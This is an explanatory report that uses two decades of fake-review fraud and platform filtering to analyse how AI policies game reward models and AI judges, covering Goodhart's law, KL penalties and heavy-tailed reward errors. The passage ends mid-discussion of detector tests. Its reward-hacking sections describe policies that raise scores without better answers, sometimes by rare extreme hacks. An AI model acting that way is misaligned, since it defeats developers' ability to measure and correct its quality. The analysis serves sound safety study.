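# What the Fight Against Fake Reviews Teaches About Gaming Learned Evaluators

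## How rating platforms and learned evaluators work

Online rating platforms such as Amazon, Yelp, Tripadvisor and Google Maps collect customer reviews and condense them into numbers, chiefly an average star rating and a position in search results. Later customers treat those numbers as a measure of quality. A good rating or search position is worth money, so some sellers invent reviews or buy them. Platforms respond by training classifiers on past cases and using them as filters to decide which reviews to publish, hide or delete. Sellers have been adapting to the ratings and the filters for about two decades.

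Developers of AI models also rely on learned measures of quality. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers train one model to score answers and then adjust a second model until its answers score highly. The scores are imperfect, and training can produce answers that score well without being good. A review site's filter and an AI laboratory's scoring model are both learned evaluators, meaning systems trained on data to score quality or authenticity. The fight against fake reviews is older and has left a long record, but how much of that record applies to AI training depends on how the two systems work.

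### From a review to a sale

To review a coffee maker on Amazon, a customer opens their order history, picks one to five stars, and adds a headline and some text. According to Amazon's *Behind the scenes*, an account of its review checks, machine learning models start to assess the review as soon as the customer clicks the button to write it. Besides the wording, the models use data that outsiders cannot see: links between accounts, sign-in activity, the reviewer's history, and earlier reports of abuse. Becky Foley, Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety, said in NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024* that the company's system relies less and less on the text of a review and more on how the reviewer posted it.

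Amazon publishes most reviews at once, blocks those it is confident are fake, and passes doubtful ones to human investigators. According to its *EU DSA Risk Assessment Report* (2025), written to comply with European platform law, Amazon hides reviews it strongly suspects and moves those it moderately suspects to the bottom of the list until it has more evidence. Tripadvisor (2025) reported that its automated checks passed 87.8% of the reviews submitted in 2024, rejected 7.3% and referred 4.9% to moderators. Yelp's software uses hundreds of signals to sort reviews into "recommended" and "not recommended", and it recommended about 70% of those Yelp received in 2025. Reviews that Yelp does not recommend stay on the site, but most visitors never see them and they do not count towards the star rating.

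Leader (2022) explained in *How reviews on Google Maps work* that Google's system examines the text, the account and the place, and can publish a review within seconds if it finds no violation. After publication, it keeps looking for patterns across reviews, such as a group of people reviewing the same cluster of businesses, or a sudden run of one-star or five-star ratings.

Once published, the review counts toward the product's rating. With a simple average, if the coffee maker has 40 reviews averaging 4.0 stars, ten more five-star reviews raise it to 4.2. Amazon's star rating has been the output of a learned system since 2015, when the company replaced the simple average with a machine-learned model that gives some reviews more weight than others, as GeekWire's *Amazon changes its influential formula for calculating product ratings* reported. Today, Amazon gives more weight to recent reviews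 and to those with a "Verified Purchase" label, which means the reviewer bought the item on Amazon and paid a price available to most shoppers.

Ratings can also affect who sees the product. Google tells business owners that more reviews and positive ratings can help their position in local search results, alongside relevance and distance. Amazon's description of its search results lists how often customers buy an item, how well the listing matches the query, availability and shipping cost, but not ratings. A rating could still raise a product's position there indirectly, by persuading more shoppers to buy. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, reports survey findings that around 70% of consumers say reviews weigh heavily in their purchases. These self-reports don't measure the monetary value of an extra star.

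### Kinds of fake review

In this report, a fake review is one that does not describe a genuine, independent experience but whose author or sponsor intends it to pass as one that does. The CMA's *Fake reviews guidance*, from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, has a similar definition based on "genuine experience". We include the word "independent" to cover reviews by customers who, for example, really used a coffee maker but get a refund only for a five-star rating. US rules address that case separately. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a letter from the US Federal Trade Commission with the text of its rule attached, lists six kinds of banned conduct, two of which matter most here. One covers reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product, or had the experience described. The other covers payment that depends on the review being positive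 or negative. The rule otherwise allows businesses to pay for reviews. In guidance for businesses, FTC staff wrote that offering a coupon to customers who describe how much they loved their visit is not allowed, because the wording implies that only praise will earn the coupon.

The simplest fakes are those that sellers invent themselves. An owner, an employee or a relative writes the review, sometimes from an account opened for the purpose. Tripadvisor's name for this is "boosting", and it made up 54% of the fake reviews the company caught in 2024. (Shares of this kind describe what a filter catches. The fakes that get through may have a quite different mix.)

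Sellers can also pay strangers to post reviews of products and places they have never seen. "Review farms" run some of these paid accounts in bulk. Paid reviews made up 4.8% of the fake reviews Tripadvisor caught, though Foley considered them more pernicious than the larger categories.

A recruited review comes from a real customer who buys the product and is secretly repaid for a favourable rating. Brokers arrange many of these deals, often through social media groups. One Italian website, Realreviews.it, offered a full refund to anyone who could prove they had posted five stars, until a Milan court ruled against it in January 2024 in a case Amazon had brought. Recruited reviews are hard for a filter to catch because the account belongs to a real person who has an ordinary shopping history and has bought the item. If the buyer pays the normal price and the refund arrives through another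 channel, the review meets both conditions for the "Verified Purchase" label. Amazon's own history of the problem moves from fake accounts to real customers, who were first offered rebates for five stars on slips of paper in packages and, most recently, have been approached directly by brokers.

Hostile reviews are meant to lower someone else's rating. A seller may post one-star reviews of a rival, and some scammers now use such reviews for extortion. They post fake one-star reviews of a business and demand payment to take them down (Samantaray, 2026, *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*).

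AI-written reviews are not a separate category of fake review. Foley thinks most of the ones on Tripadvisor come from real travellers who wanted more polished prose. The company removes them anyway, but detecting machine-written text is a different task from detecting fake reviews.

### Two things to game

A seller who wants a better reputation faces two learned systems. One produces the quality signal, the number or rank that buyers act on, and the other filters out fake reviews that would distort it. A seller can game the first without triggering the second. For example, a dentist who asks only visibly happy patients for reviews will get a flattering average made up entirely of honest reviews, which a filter for fakes won't catch. (FTC staff note that the rule on fake reviews doesn't specifically ban this, though the practice could break the wider law on deceptive practices.) Getting fake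 reviews past the filter requires finding out which accounts, timings and wordings it lets through, and Osborne describes brokers whose methods of avoiding detection have kept pace with the platforms' efforts. On Amazon the two systems overlap, since the model behind the star rating also weighs signs of authenticity.

Three terms help describe what goes wrong. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one wants to know. A restaurant's star rating, for example, is a proxy for how much the next customer will enjoy the meal. Ground truth means labels or measurements of the thing itself. Tripadvisor gets some by having investigators pose as brokers, so that when somebody posts a review for them, they know for certain that it was paid for. A false positive is a case that an evaluator wrongly flags. In an example from Amazon, a product may collect reviews in a rush because the seller bought advertising.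 A filter that treated every rush as fraud would hide honest customers' reviews.

It is hard even to count false positives without knowing which reviews are fake. Singhal and Pacheco (2025), in *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*, found that Yelp's software disproportionately puts less-established users' reviews in the "not recommended" section. Some of those users are presumably honest newcomers and others throwaway accounts, so the disparity alone doesn't show which reviews were wrongly filtered.

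### How developers train and use a reward model

A reward model plays the part of the quality signal in AI training. It is a model trained on human preferences to give an AI's answer a score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how such scores fail, set out the standard recipe. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each person prefers. They then fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

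P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible, and the model can then score answers that no person has read. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 7 is not good or bad by itself. The data also doesn't record why people made each choice, so picking an answer because it was correct looks the same as picking one because it sounded authoritative.

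An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade the output of another model. It typically receives the question, one or more answers and a list of criteria, then returns a grade or names the better answer. Developers can use its choices in place of human ones, which is far cheaper, but Wang and colleagues point out that the training signal then takes on the judge's blind spots. For code and mathematics, developers often replace the learned evaluator with a program that runs tests or checks the final answer. These programs can also be gamed, since a lucky guess with invented reasoning passes the same check as a sound derivation.

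The model under training is the policy, a rule that turns prompts into outputs. Policy optimization changes it step by step. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the evaluator scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Then the cycle repeats with the altered policy. In the usual form the algorithm maximizes

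average score − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where the reference model is normally the policy as it stood before this training began. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the reference model opens half its answers with a compliment and the policy does so nine times in ten, the divergence on that one choice is about 0.37; if their habits match, it is zero. The number β sets how dearly the policy pays for moving away.

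In the ideal case, the policy that maximizes the expression gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β). With β at 1, an extra point of score makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to other answers. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but it doesn't measure whether the change is an improvement, so learning to check arithmetic and learning to flatter the reader can incur the same penalty.

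This leaves the policy exposed to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people start aiming for it. A call centre that pays staff by the number of calls they finish will get short calls, whether or not they solve anyone's problem. Wang and colleagues explain how this happens with a reward model. Early in training, higher scores mostly go with better answers. Strong optimization then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable and can depend mostly on surface features such as tone and formatting. Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that do not serve its purpose. Overoptimization is the stage at which true quality stalls or falls while the score keeps rising.

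Their survey attributes much of this to compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities to one number, so outputs as different as a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. Star ratings also compress, so a simple average counts five stars from a recruited customer the same as five from a delighted one.

### A hypothesis about the two systems

The resemblance suggests the hypothesis that policies will game reward models and AI judges as sellers have gamed ratings and filters, and that the defences that worked on platforms will work in training. This might be wrong, because sellers plan, pay for each fake and can be taken to court, whereas a policy changes because an algorithm adjusts its parameters. The two systems may also differ in how errors are discovered. If a coffee maker with a bought rating of 4.2 really deserves 3, later honest buyers will tend to pull the average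 down at no cost to the platform. In AI training, somebody usually has to collect the ground-truth labels. The table pairs the parts that the hypothesis treats as equivalent.

| Role | Rating platform | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| The optimizer | Seller, with any brokers | Policy, with the algorithm that trains it |
| What it produces | Listings and fake reviews | Answers and other outputs |
| The proxy it raises | Star rating or search position | Reward score or judge's grade |
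| What it gains | Sales | Parameter changes that make the behaviour more likely |
| The guard | Filter | Checks that look for reward hacking |
| What holds it back | Price of fakes, risk of penalties | KL penalty |
| Later evidence of true quality | Reviews from later honest buyers | Ground-truth labels |

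## What mathematical models predict about gaming a learned evaluator

A mathematical model of gaming starts from assumptions about what manipulators want, what they give up by manipulating and what everyone else knows, and derives how each side will behave. The model shows which assumptions a prediction depends on, but it can't establish that real sellers or trained policies behave as predicted. Some assumptions that are reasonable for a review site are wrong for AI training.

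### When inflated ratings still inform buyers

Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, showed that fake reviews can make ratings more informative. In the model, firms pay to post anonymous praise of their own products, and consumers infer quality from the mix of honest and planted messages. If better firms plant more praise than worse ones, the gap between good and bad products widens, and consumers learn more from the forum than they would without the manipulation. Consumers learn less when worse firms plant more, because the gap narrows.

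A simple version of the model writes a product's rating as

R = θ + F + ε

where θ is true quality, F is the inflation from fake reviews and ε is the noise in honest opinion. Suppose that firms inflate by F = 1 + bθ, and that consumers know this. They subtract the 1 from every rating, which leaves (1 + b)θ plus the same noise as before. If quality and noise vary equally, quality accounts for half of the variation in ratings when nobody manipulates. With b at 0.5, so that better firms inflate more, it accounts for 69%. With b at −0.5 it accounts for 20%, and at −1 the worse firms have made up the whole difference and the ratings contain only noise.

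The sign of b depends on which firms gain most from an extra fake review. In Dellarocas's model, there is an equilibrium in which better firms manipulate more if a firm's net payoff is supermodular in quality and manipulation, meaning that the gain from a little more manipulation grows with quality. If the payoff is submodular, the gain shrinks with quality and worse firms manipulate more. For example, a rise from 4.6 to 4.7 stars might bring many more sales than a rise from 3.6 to 3.7, which would give the better product more reason to cheat. But if shoppers only check whether a product has at least four stars, a small rise helps a product at 3.9 a lot and does nothing for one at 4.7. We need data on who buys reviews to tell which case holds on Amazon.

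Even where ratings become more informative, firms may wish that manipulation were impossible. Dellarocas found that in a broad class of settings, if honest opinions are precise enough, firms of every quality and society as a whole would be better off without it. But no firm can stop alone, because consumers in the example take a point off every rating, and a firm that plants no reviews looks a point worse than it is. Aköz, Arbatli and Celik (2020), in *Manipulation Through Biased Product Reviews*, also found that high-quality and low-quality firms both always put some effort into manipulation. In this setting, a filter reduces the waste by making manipulation more expensive. As the amount of honest content grows, most of that benefit goes to firms rather than consumers.

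I would call the consumers the weak point of all this.

To correct for fake reviews, consumers have to know how much firms of each quality inflate their ratings. *Oligopoly Competition in Fake Reviews* (Yasui and Yoshimoto, 2025) examines what happens when they do and when they don't. In its main model, two competing firms each learn their own quality, choose how much to inflate their rating at a cost that grows with the square of the inflation, and set prices once the ratings are public. If consumers anticipate the inflation correctly, expected prices and quantities are the same as without manipulation, and consumers are better off on average because the inflated ratings carry more information. Tougher competition reduces the number of fake reviews because there is less profit to gain.

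The results change when consumers take ratings at face value. They buy too much of the overrated products and are worse off. Firms can now use fake reviews to take each other's customers, so tougher competition can increase the number of fakes. Only the consumers' beliefs differ between the two versions of the model; the firms and their costs are the same. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of Amazon, measured those beliefs with a survey experiment on how common shoppers think fake reviews are. Policy optimization is closer to the naive version, because the algorithm uses the reward score without correcting for inflation.

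Glazer, Herrera and Perry (2021), in *Fake Reviews*, went further and concluded that no policy serves a platform's readers better than publishing every review. In their model, a product is either good or bad, and a review is a number between 0 and 1. Honest reviewers report their experience as a number that tends to be higher if the product is good. Fake reviewers don't know the quality and want readers to think well of the product. Readers know what share of reviewers is honest, but not which ones.

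A fake reviewer who always posted the same number would be easy to recognise. In the model's only equilibrium, fake reviewers spread their reviews over the top of the scale, in proportions that make every review in that range equally persuasive. Glazer and colleagues give an example in which three quarters of reviewers are honest and readers start out thinking that the product has a 50% chance of being good. A review of 0.6 raises that to 60%, as it would without fakes. Every review from about 0.67 upwards raises it to 67%, whereas an honest 0.95 would raise it to 95% if there were no fakes. This limits how far fake reviewers can mislead readers, but it also makes the most enthusiastic honest reviews much less persuasive. Readers still learn from each review, but more slowly than they would without fakes.

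Deleting or merging extreme reviews doesn't help in this model, because fake reviewers switch to whatever is now most persuasive and honest reviews lose detail. But the proof assumes that the platform has only the review itself to go on, while real filters use much more information. The proof also assumes a fixed share of fake reviewers, so a filter can't deter cheating by raising its cost, which is the benefit Dellarocas expected. The result is a good argument against filtering on star ratings alone, but it is little evidence against filters with better information.

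### Getting caught on purpose

Maio, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Can ML Solve Fake Reviews?*, gave the platform the best filter that its data allow and asked whether that would be enough. In their Fake Reviews Game, honest reviews follow a fixed probability distribution p over the features that the filter can see. In each round the attacker chooses a distribution q for its fakes and the share a of all submissions that they will make up. The platform receives the mixture

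r = (1 − a)p + aq

and has to label each review as honest or fake. The game assumes that it always has the Bayes-optimal filter, which makes the fewest possible errors. For each kind of review x, this filter compares the honest part of the mixture, (1 − a)p(x), with the fake part, aq(x), and accepts the kind if the honest part is larger.

Maio and colleagues proposed that the attacker wants to change the output of something that uses the accepted reviews, such as a recommendation algorithm, and they named this a downstream attack. They rejected the usual picture of fake reviews as an attempt to evade detection. An attacker who only wanted to get fakes past the filter should make them look exactly like honest reviews, with q equal to p, but this would be pointless because the accepted reviews would have the same mix of ratings as before.

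To see how much difference this makes, suppose half of a product's honest reviews give it five stars and half give it one star, so the honest mean is 3. The seller submits fake one-star reviews of its own product, which make up 40% of all submissions.

| Kind of review | Honest share of submissions | Fake share of submissions | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 0.3 | 0 | Accept |
| One star | 0.3 | 0.4 | Reject |

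Most one-star reviews are fake, so the best filter rejects them all. It classifies 70% of submissions correctly, compared with 60% for a platform that publishes everything. The filter catches every fake, but it also rejects the honest one-star reviews, because the fakes made them look suspicious. The seller's displayed mean therefore rises from 3 to 5.

The seller needs enough fakes to outnumber the honest one-star reviews, which in this example takes more than a third of submissions. If fakes made up only 30%, the filter would publish everything, and the displayed mean would fall to 2.4. Estimates of how common fakes are vary widely. *Reviews in motion* (2022), a study of Yelp, cites rates of 2–6% across six platforms and other estimates of 50–70%. A third of a whole platform's reviews is a large number, but if the filter evaluates each product separately, the seller of a coffee maker with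 40 honest reviews, half of them one-star, needs only 21 fakes.

The outcome also depends on what the platform does with old reviews. With online construction, it judges each round's submissions as they arrive and keeps the accepted ones for good. Maio and colleagues found that an attacker can then produce any distribution of accepted reviews, given enough rounds, by controlling which kinds the filter accepts in each round. With batch construction, the platform stores all submissions and reclassifies them every round. (*Reviews in motion* documented that Yelp reclassifies old reviews.) The attacker still controls which kinds the filter rejects, but the accepted reviews can't differ too much from the honest ones.

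To compare the two methods, suppose the product starts with 1,000 honest reviews and each round adds 600 honest reviews and 400 one-star fakes. The displayed mean then changes as follows.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 3.00 | 3.46 | 4.09 | 4.29 | 4.50 |
| Batch | 3.00 | 2.60 | 2.36 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Under batch construction, the old honest reviews protect the rating at first, and the seller's fakes hurt the seller. By round six, the fakes outnumber all the honest one-star reviews ever submitted, and the filter removes all those one-star reviews, including the ones from before the attack. The batch method still limits the seller, because fakes cannot outnumber honest reviews within any kind of review that the filter accepts. If both five-star and one-star reviews stay visible, the five-star reviews can therefore outnumber the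 one-star reviews by at most two to one, which gives a mean of 3.67. The seller can get that rating or a suspiciously perfect 5, but not the 4.5 that online construction allows.

These results depend on how the platform weighs its errors. If it counts hiding an honest review as twice as bad as publishing a fake, the filter rejects one-star reviews only when fakes outnumber honest ones by two to one. The seller's 40% is then too few. But the fakes now stay up and the mean drops to 2.2, which is what a hostile competitor would want. (Published hostile fakes can have surprising effects of their own. *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (2026) reports that manipulated reviews improved an app's sales ranking within a week even when they were negative, because the extra reviews made the app more visible.)

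A more questionable assumption is that the attacker can create any kind of review. Suppose the filter also has purchase records, and that every honest reviewer bought the product and no fake reviewer did. The filter can then separate the two groups perfectly, and the mean returns to 3. The seller could restore the attack by paying for purchases, but would need at least one for each honest review it hid. The game proves that an accurate filter isn't sufficient protection, but it leaves out costs, so it can't show how often such an attack would be worth the money.

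### What it costs to change a feature

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) builds its model around those costs. In its opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school starts using the number of books in admissions, parents can fill an attic with unread books, and the number no longer predicts how well a child will do.

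The model is a game between two players, called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant starts with features x, looks at the classifier, and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant picks the y that maximizes

f(y) − c(x, y)

and Jury wants to maximize the probability that its decision about the altered features matches the correct label for the original ones. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant makes a change only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2.

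In one model, a filter uses only the number of purchases an account has made. The model assumes, unrealistically, that accounts with six or more purchases always write genuine reviews and that the rest always write fakes. Each further purchase costs 0.5 on the model's scale. If the platform publishes a cutoff of six, the owners of accounts with three, four or five purchases will buy enough to reach it, for at most 1.5, and their fakes will get through. A cutoff of nine blocks the fakes and still lets genuine reviewers pass, because an account with five purchases would have to spend 2 to reach it, which isn't worth it, while an account with six has to spend only 1.5.

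By contrast, suppose a filter looks only at the length of a review. If 100 more words cost 0.1 and the site allows at most 500 words, anyone can go from the shortest review to the longest for 0.5. Everyone will meet whatever cutoff the platform publishes, so length can't separate honest reviews from fakes, even if it did so perfectly before the platform used it. The cutoff a platform needs also depends on how much acceptance is worth. If acceptance became four times as valuable, a purchase would cost only 0.125 on the same scale, and the platform would have to raise its cutoff from nine purchases to 21.

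Hardt and colleagues proved a more general result for what they call separable costs. In the simplest case, each set of features has a fixed value, and the cost of moving from one set to another is the new value minus the old one, or zero if the new value is lower. Jury can then do as well as possible by accepting every set of features whose value reaches a single cutoff. Jury only has to learn that cutoff from labelled examples, and an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best one. With general cost functions, even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers classifiers that are only locally optimal.

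They also tried the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places, using 15 features of 7,076 short tips, half of them labelled as spam. A feature's cost was mostly the revenue a spammer would lose by changing it. A spammer loses almost nothing by adding words or capital letters, so those features got a coefficient of 0.1. Removing a web address or phone number defeats the purpose of the message, and gaining followers is difficult, so those changes got a coefficient of 1. They compared the cost-based classifier with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming. The cost-based classifier was more accurate even when spammers could make only small changes, and even when its assumed costs were substantially wrong. Hybrids of the two often gave a better balance between ordinary accuracy and resistance to gaming.

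That evidence is encouraging but limited. The spam was real, but the researchers calculated how spammers would respond to each classifier instead of observing them. The calculation used hand-chosen values, which the researchers called "rather arbitrary", for how hard each feature would be to change. Real spammers might also find a change that none of the 15 features captures.

The model also assumes that honest customers respond to the cutoff. A cutoff of nine works only if a customer with six purchases makes three more just to have a review published, and hardly anyone would. If only cheats respond, the platform has to choose between shutting out honest customers with six to eight purchases, as a cutoff of nine does, and letting in fakes from accounts with three to five, as a cutoff of six does. Jury's payoff also leaves out what honest customers spend to be accepted.

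It is also a strong assumption that Contestant knows the classifier, since platforms keep their filters secret. Hardt and colleagues considered secrecy a weak defence, because details leak and outsiders can learn a good deal from a classifier's decisions. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Contestant instead estimates the classifier from data. Similarly, a policy in training has no description of the reward model, but the training algorithm receives a score for every answer the policy tries.

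### Rare answers with enormous scores

In AI training, the closest equivalent to these costs is the KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether that penalty protects true quality when the reward model makes mistakes. They wrote the reward score as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. The answer turned out to depend on how often the error is extremely large.

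A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For instance, the probability of a value above 1,000 is one in a billion under a tail of 1/t³, but under the exponential tail e^−t it has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Exponential and normal distributions are light-tailed.

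Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference model stays arbitrarily close to zero. The policy gives its usual answers nearly all the time and, very occasionally, one with an extremely high score. Suppose it gives answers scoring above t with probability 10/t. Those answers add at least ten points to its average score whatever t is, while the KL divergence can be made as small as you like by choosing a large enough t.

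| Score exceeded by the rare answers (t) | How often the policy gives them | KL divergence, heavy tail (1/t³) | KL divergence, light tail (e^−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When β, the weight on the penalty, is 1, the light-tailed policy gains ten points and loses about ten to the penalty. The heavy-tailed policy gains at least as much and loses almost nothing. If true value is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence is close to zero must have almost the same average true value as the reference model, so almost all of the heavy-tailed policy's gain is error. This is the "catastrophic Goodhart" in the paper's title.

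The outcome is much better if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other. True value then grows without bound as developers relax the KL penalty, provided that it has no upper limit. The outcome depends on the error in the same way if developers drop the penalty and keep only answers that score above a threshold. Under somewhat stronger conditions, raising the threshold yields answers of only average quality when the error is heavy-tailed, because a very high score then nearly always comes from an extreme error rather than from a good answer with a moderate error. When the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, raising the threshold yields better and better answers.

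The theorem implies that bad policies with high scores and low divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues thought ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, which could still improve true quality. They were more worried about setups that hold the divergence at a target. A policy that already hacks the reward occasionally can raise its score by making those hacks more extreme, without necessarily increasing the divergence, and its other answers can get worse.

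A limit on the score removes the heavy tail. Star ratings are capped at five, so one fake review can raise a 4.0-star average over 40 reviews by at most about 0.02 stars. Developers can clip reward scores in the same way, but clipping can discard important information. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its reward stopped counting them.

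The same paper tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model would score as highly as possible. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out extreme scores elsewhere, and both models are small by current standards.

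Light tails alone don't make a reward model safe, because the reassuring theorem also requires the model's errors to be independent of true quality. Suppose that a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers exactly right but makes large, unbiased errors on middling ones. The highest scores will then go mostly to middling answers with large errors in their favor, and raising the threshold can't lift average quality beyond the top of the middling range. Something like this may explain why true quality fell under optimization in earlier experiments, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to be light-tailed. They suspected that the models' errors depend on true quality, since heavily overrated answers may have features that people dislike. They concluded that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training with imperfect reward models has worked as well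 as it has.

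## How well classifiers detect fake reviews in tests

The filter in the Fake Reviews Game makes as few errors as its data allow. Real filters make more, and to measure how many, researchers need reviews they already know to be real or fake, which are scarce. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of research on detecting lies in text. Of the 289 reports it covered, 120 used fake reviews, and only 36 used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

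Researchers have tested fake-review detectors using labels from four sources: reviews that copy other reviews, fakes that researchers commissioned, the decisions of a platform's own filter, and sellers whom researchers saw buying reviews. A high score means something different for each source.

Most tests report accuracy, the share of cases the classifier labels correctly. Some report AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest review. Guessing gets an AUC of 0.5, and 50% accuracy if half the cases are fake.

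### Copied reviews

For *Opinion Spam and Analysis* (2008), Jindal and Liu collected 5.8 million Amazon reviews in June 2006. They tried to label fakes by reading reviews but gave up, because a careful fake looks like any other review. Instead they searched for copies. They broke each review into pairs of adjacent words and called two reviews duplicates if at least 90% of the distinct pairs in the two combined appeared in both. They ignored repeats by one account on one product, which often came from clicking the submit button twice. That left 55,319 duplicates, which they considered almost certain fakes. In 50,869 cases, a single account had posted the same text on different products.

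They then trained a classifier to separate 4,488 of the duplicates from 218,514 other reviews of manufactured goods, using features that did not measure copying. With all these features, including the rating, the reviewer's history and the product's price, it reached an AUC of 0.78. With only crude text features, like the share of positive words or capital letters, it reached 0.63. By comparison, the AUC was 0.987 for advertisements, questions and comments about brands, which people can easily recognise and label by hand.

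Copied reviews are useful as labels only if they resemble other fakes. To check this, Jindal and Liu had the classifier rank reviews that were not copies. Some reviewers had rated several products of one brand, always more than a star below the average, and 44% of their reviews fell in the most suspicious tenth of the ranking, compared with the 10% expected by chance. But reviews more than a star above the average ranked as less suspicious than they would have by chance, and Jindal and Liu inferred that sellers rarely planted positive reviews.

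The classifier may have learned only what copiers look like. Other researchers later observed Amazon sellers buying reviews, and those sellers bought only positive ones. The observations are more than a decade apart, so both could be right for their time, but a classifier trained on copies can't settle the question.

### Fakes written for a dollar

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, thought copied reviews were unlikely to be typical of fake reviews and noted that plagiarism software might find them anyway, so they commissioned their own fakes. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, they paid 400 people a dollar each to review one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. They asked each writer to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, flattering review for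 a travel site.

They took the honest half from five-star Tripadvisor reviews of the same hotels. They left out reviews by first-time authors, which they considered more likely to be fake, and chose 400 of the remaining 2,124 to match the fakes in length.

A support vector machine that counted single words and pairs of adjacent words classified 89.6% of the reviews correctly when tested on hotels it had not seen in training. Three undergraduates who read 160 of the reviews scored 62%, 57% and 53%, and the two lower scores could easily be luck. All three tended to judge reviews genuine, and one labelled fewer than 12% of them as fake.

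Words such as "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location" pointed to honest reviews, while "husband", "vacation" and "luxury" pointed to fakes. Ott and colleagues suggested that people who have never seen a room find it hard to describe its layout, so they write about the trip instead.

However, Mechanical Turk workers wrote the fake half of the data and Tripadvisor users wrote the truthful half, so a classifier could score well just by telling the two groups apart. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) examined this problem with product reviews. A classifier that separated fake reviews by paid study participants from Amazon reviews scored almost the same as one that separated *truthful* reviews by study participants from Amazon reviews. Much of the first classifier's accuracy may therefore have come from detecting a review's source rather than detecting lies. Another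 possible explanation, also given in the study, is that some of the Amazon reviews were fake.

### Yelp's filter as the answer key

Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, tried the word-pair method on Yelp reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in Chicago. They counted a review as fake if Yelp had filtered it out and as honest otherwise, and they trained and tested the classifier on equal numbers of each.

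| Features | Commissioned hotel fakes | Yelp hotels | Yelp restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 89.6% | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Reviewer behaviour | No data | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | No data | 84.8% | 86.1% |

Their version of the method reached 88.8% accuracy on the commissioned fakes, so it wasn't at fault. When they copied the earlier set-up more closely, by using four- and five-star reviews of popular hotels, accuracy was still only 64.9% with word pairs and 67.6% with single words. Classifiers they trained on the commissioned fakes and tested on Yelp's hotel reviews were 52% to 55% accurate, little better than chance. A platform that relied on the 89.6% result and trained its filter on commissioned fakes would have had almost no protection.

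Mukherjee and colleagues considered two explanations for the gap. Yelp's labels might be noisy, or the commissioned fakes might be unusually easy to spot. To investigate, they pooled all the fake reviews into one text and all the honest ones into another, and estimated how often each word occurs in each. If F(w) is a word's frequency in the fake text and N(w) its frequency in the non-fake text, then

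KL(F‖N) = Σ F(w) log₂ [F(w) / N(w)]

with the sum running over all words. This is the same KL divergence that measures how far a policy has moved in AI training. It is large when fakes often use words that honest reviews rarely use. Swapping F and N gives KL(N‖F), which is large when honest reviews often use words that fakes rarely use.

KL(F‖N) and KL(N‖F) can be very different. Suppose one word makes up 10% of the fake text and 0.1% of the honest text, while the other words keep the same proportions to one another. Then KL(F‖N) is 0.53 and KL(N‖F) is 0.14. Mukherjee and colleagues also calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far each text is from an even blend of the two. It runs from 0, for identical word frequencies, to 1, for texts with no words in common.

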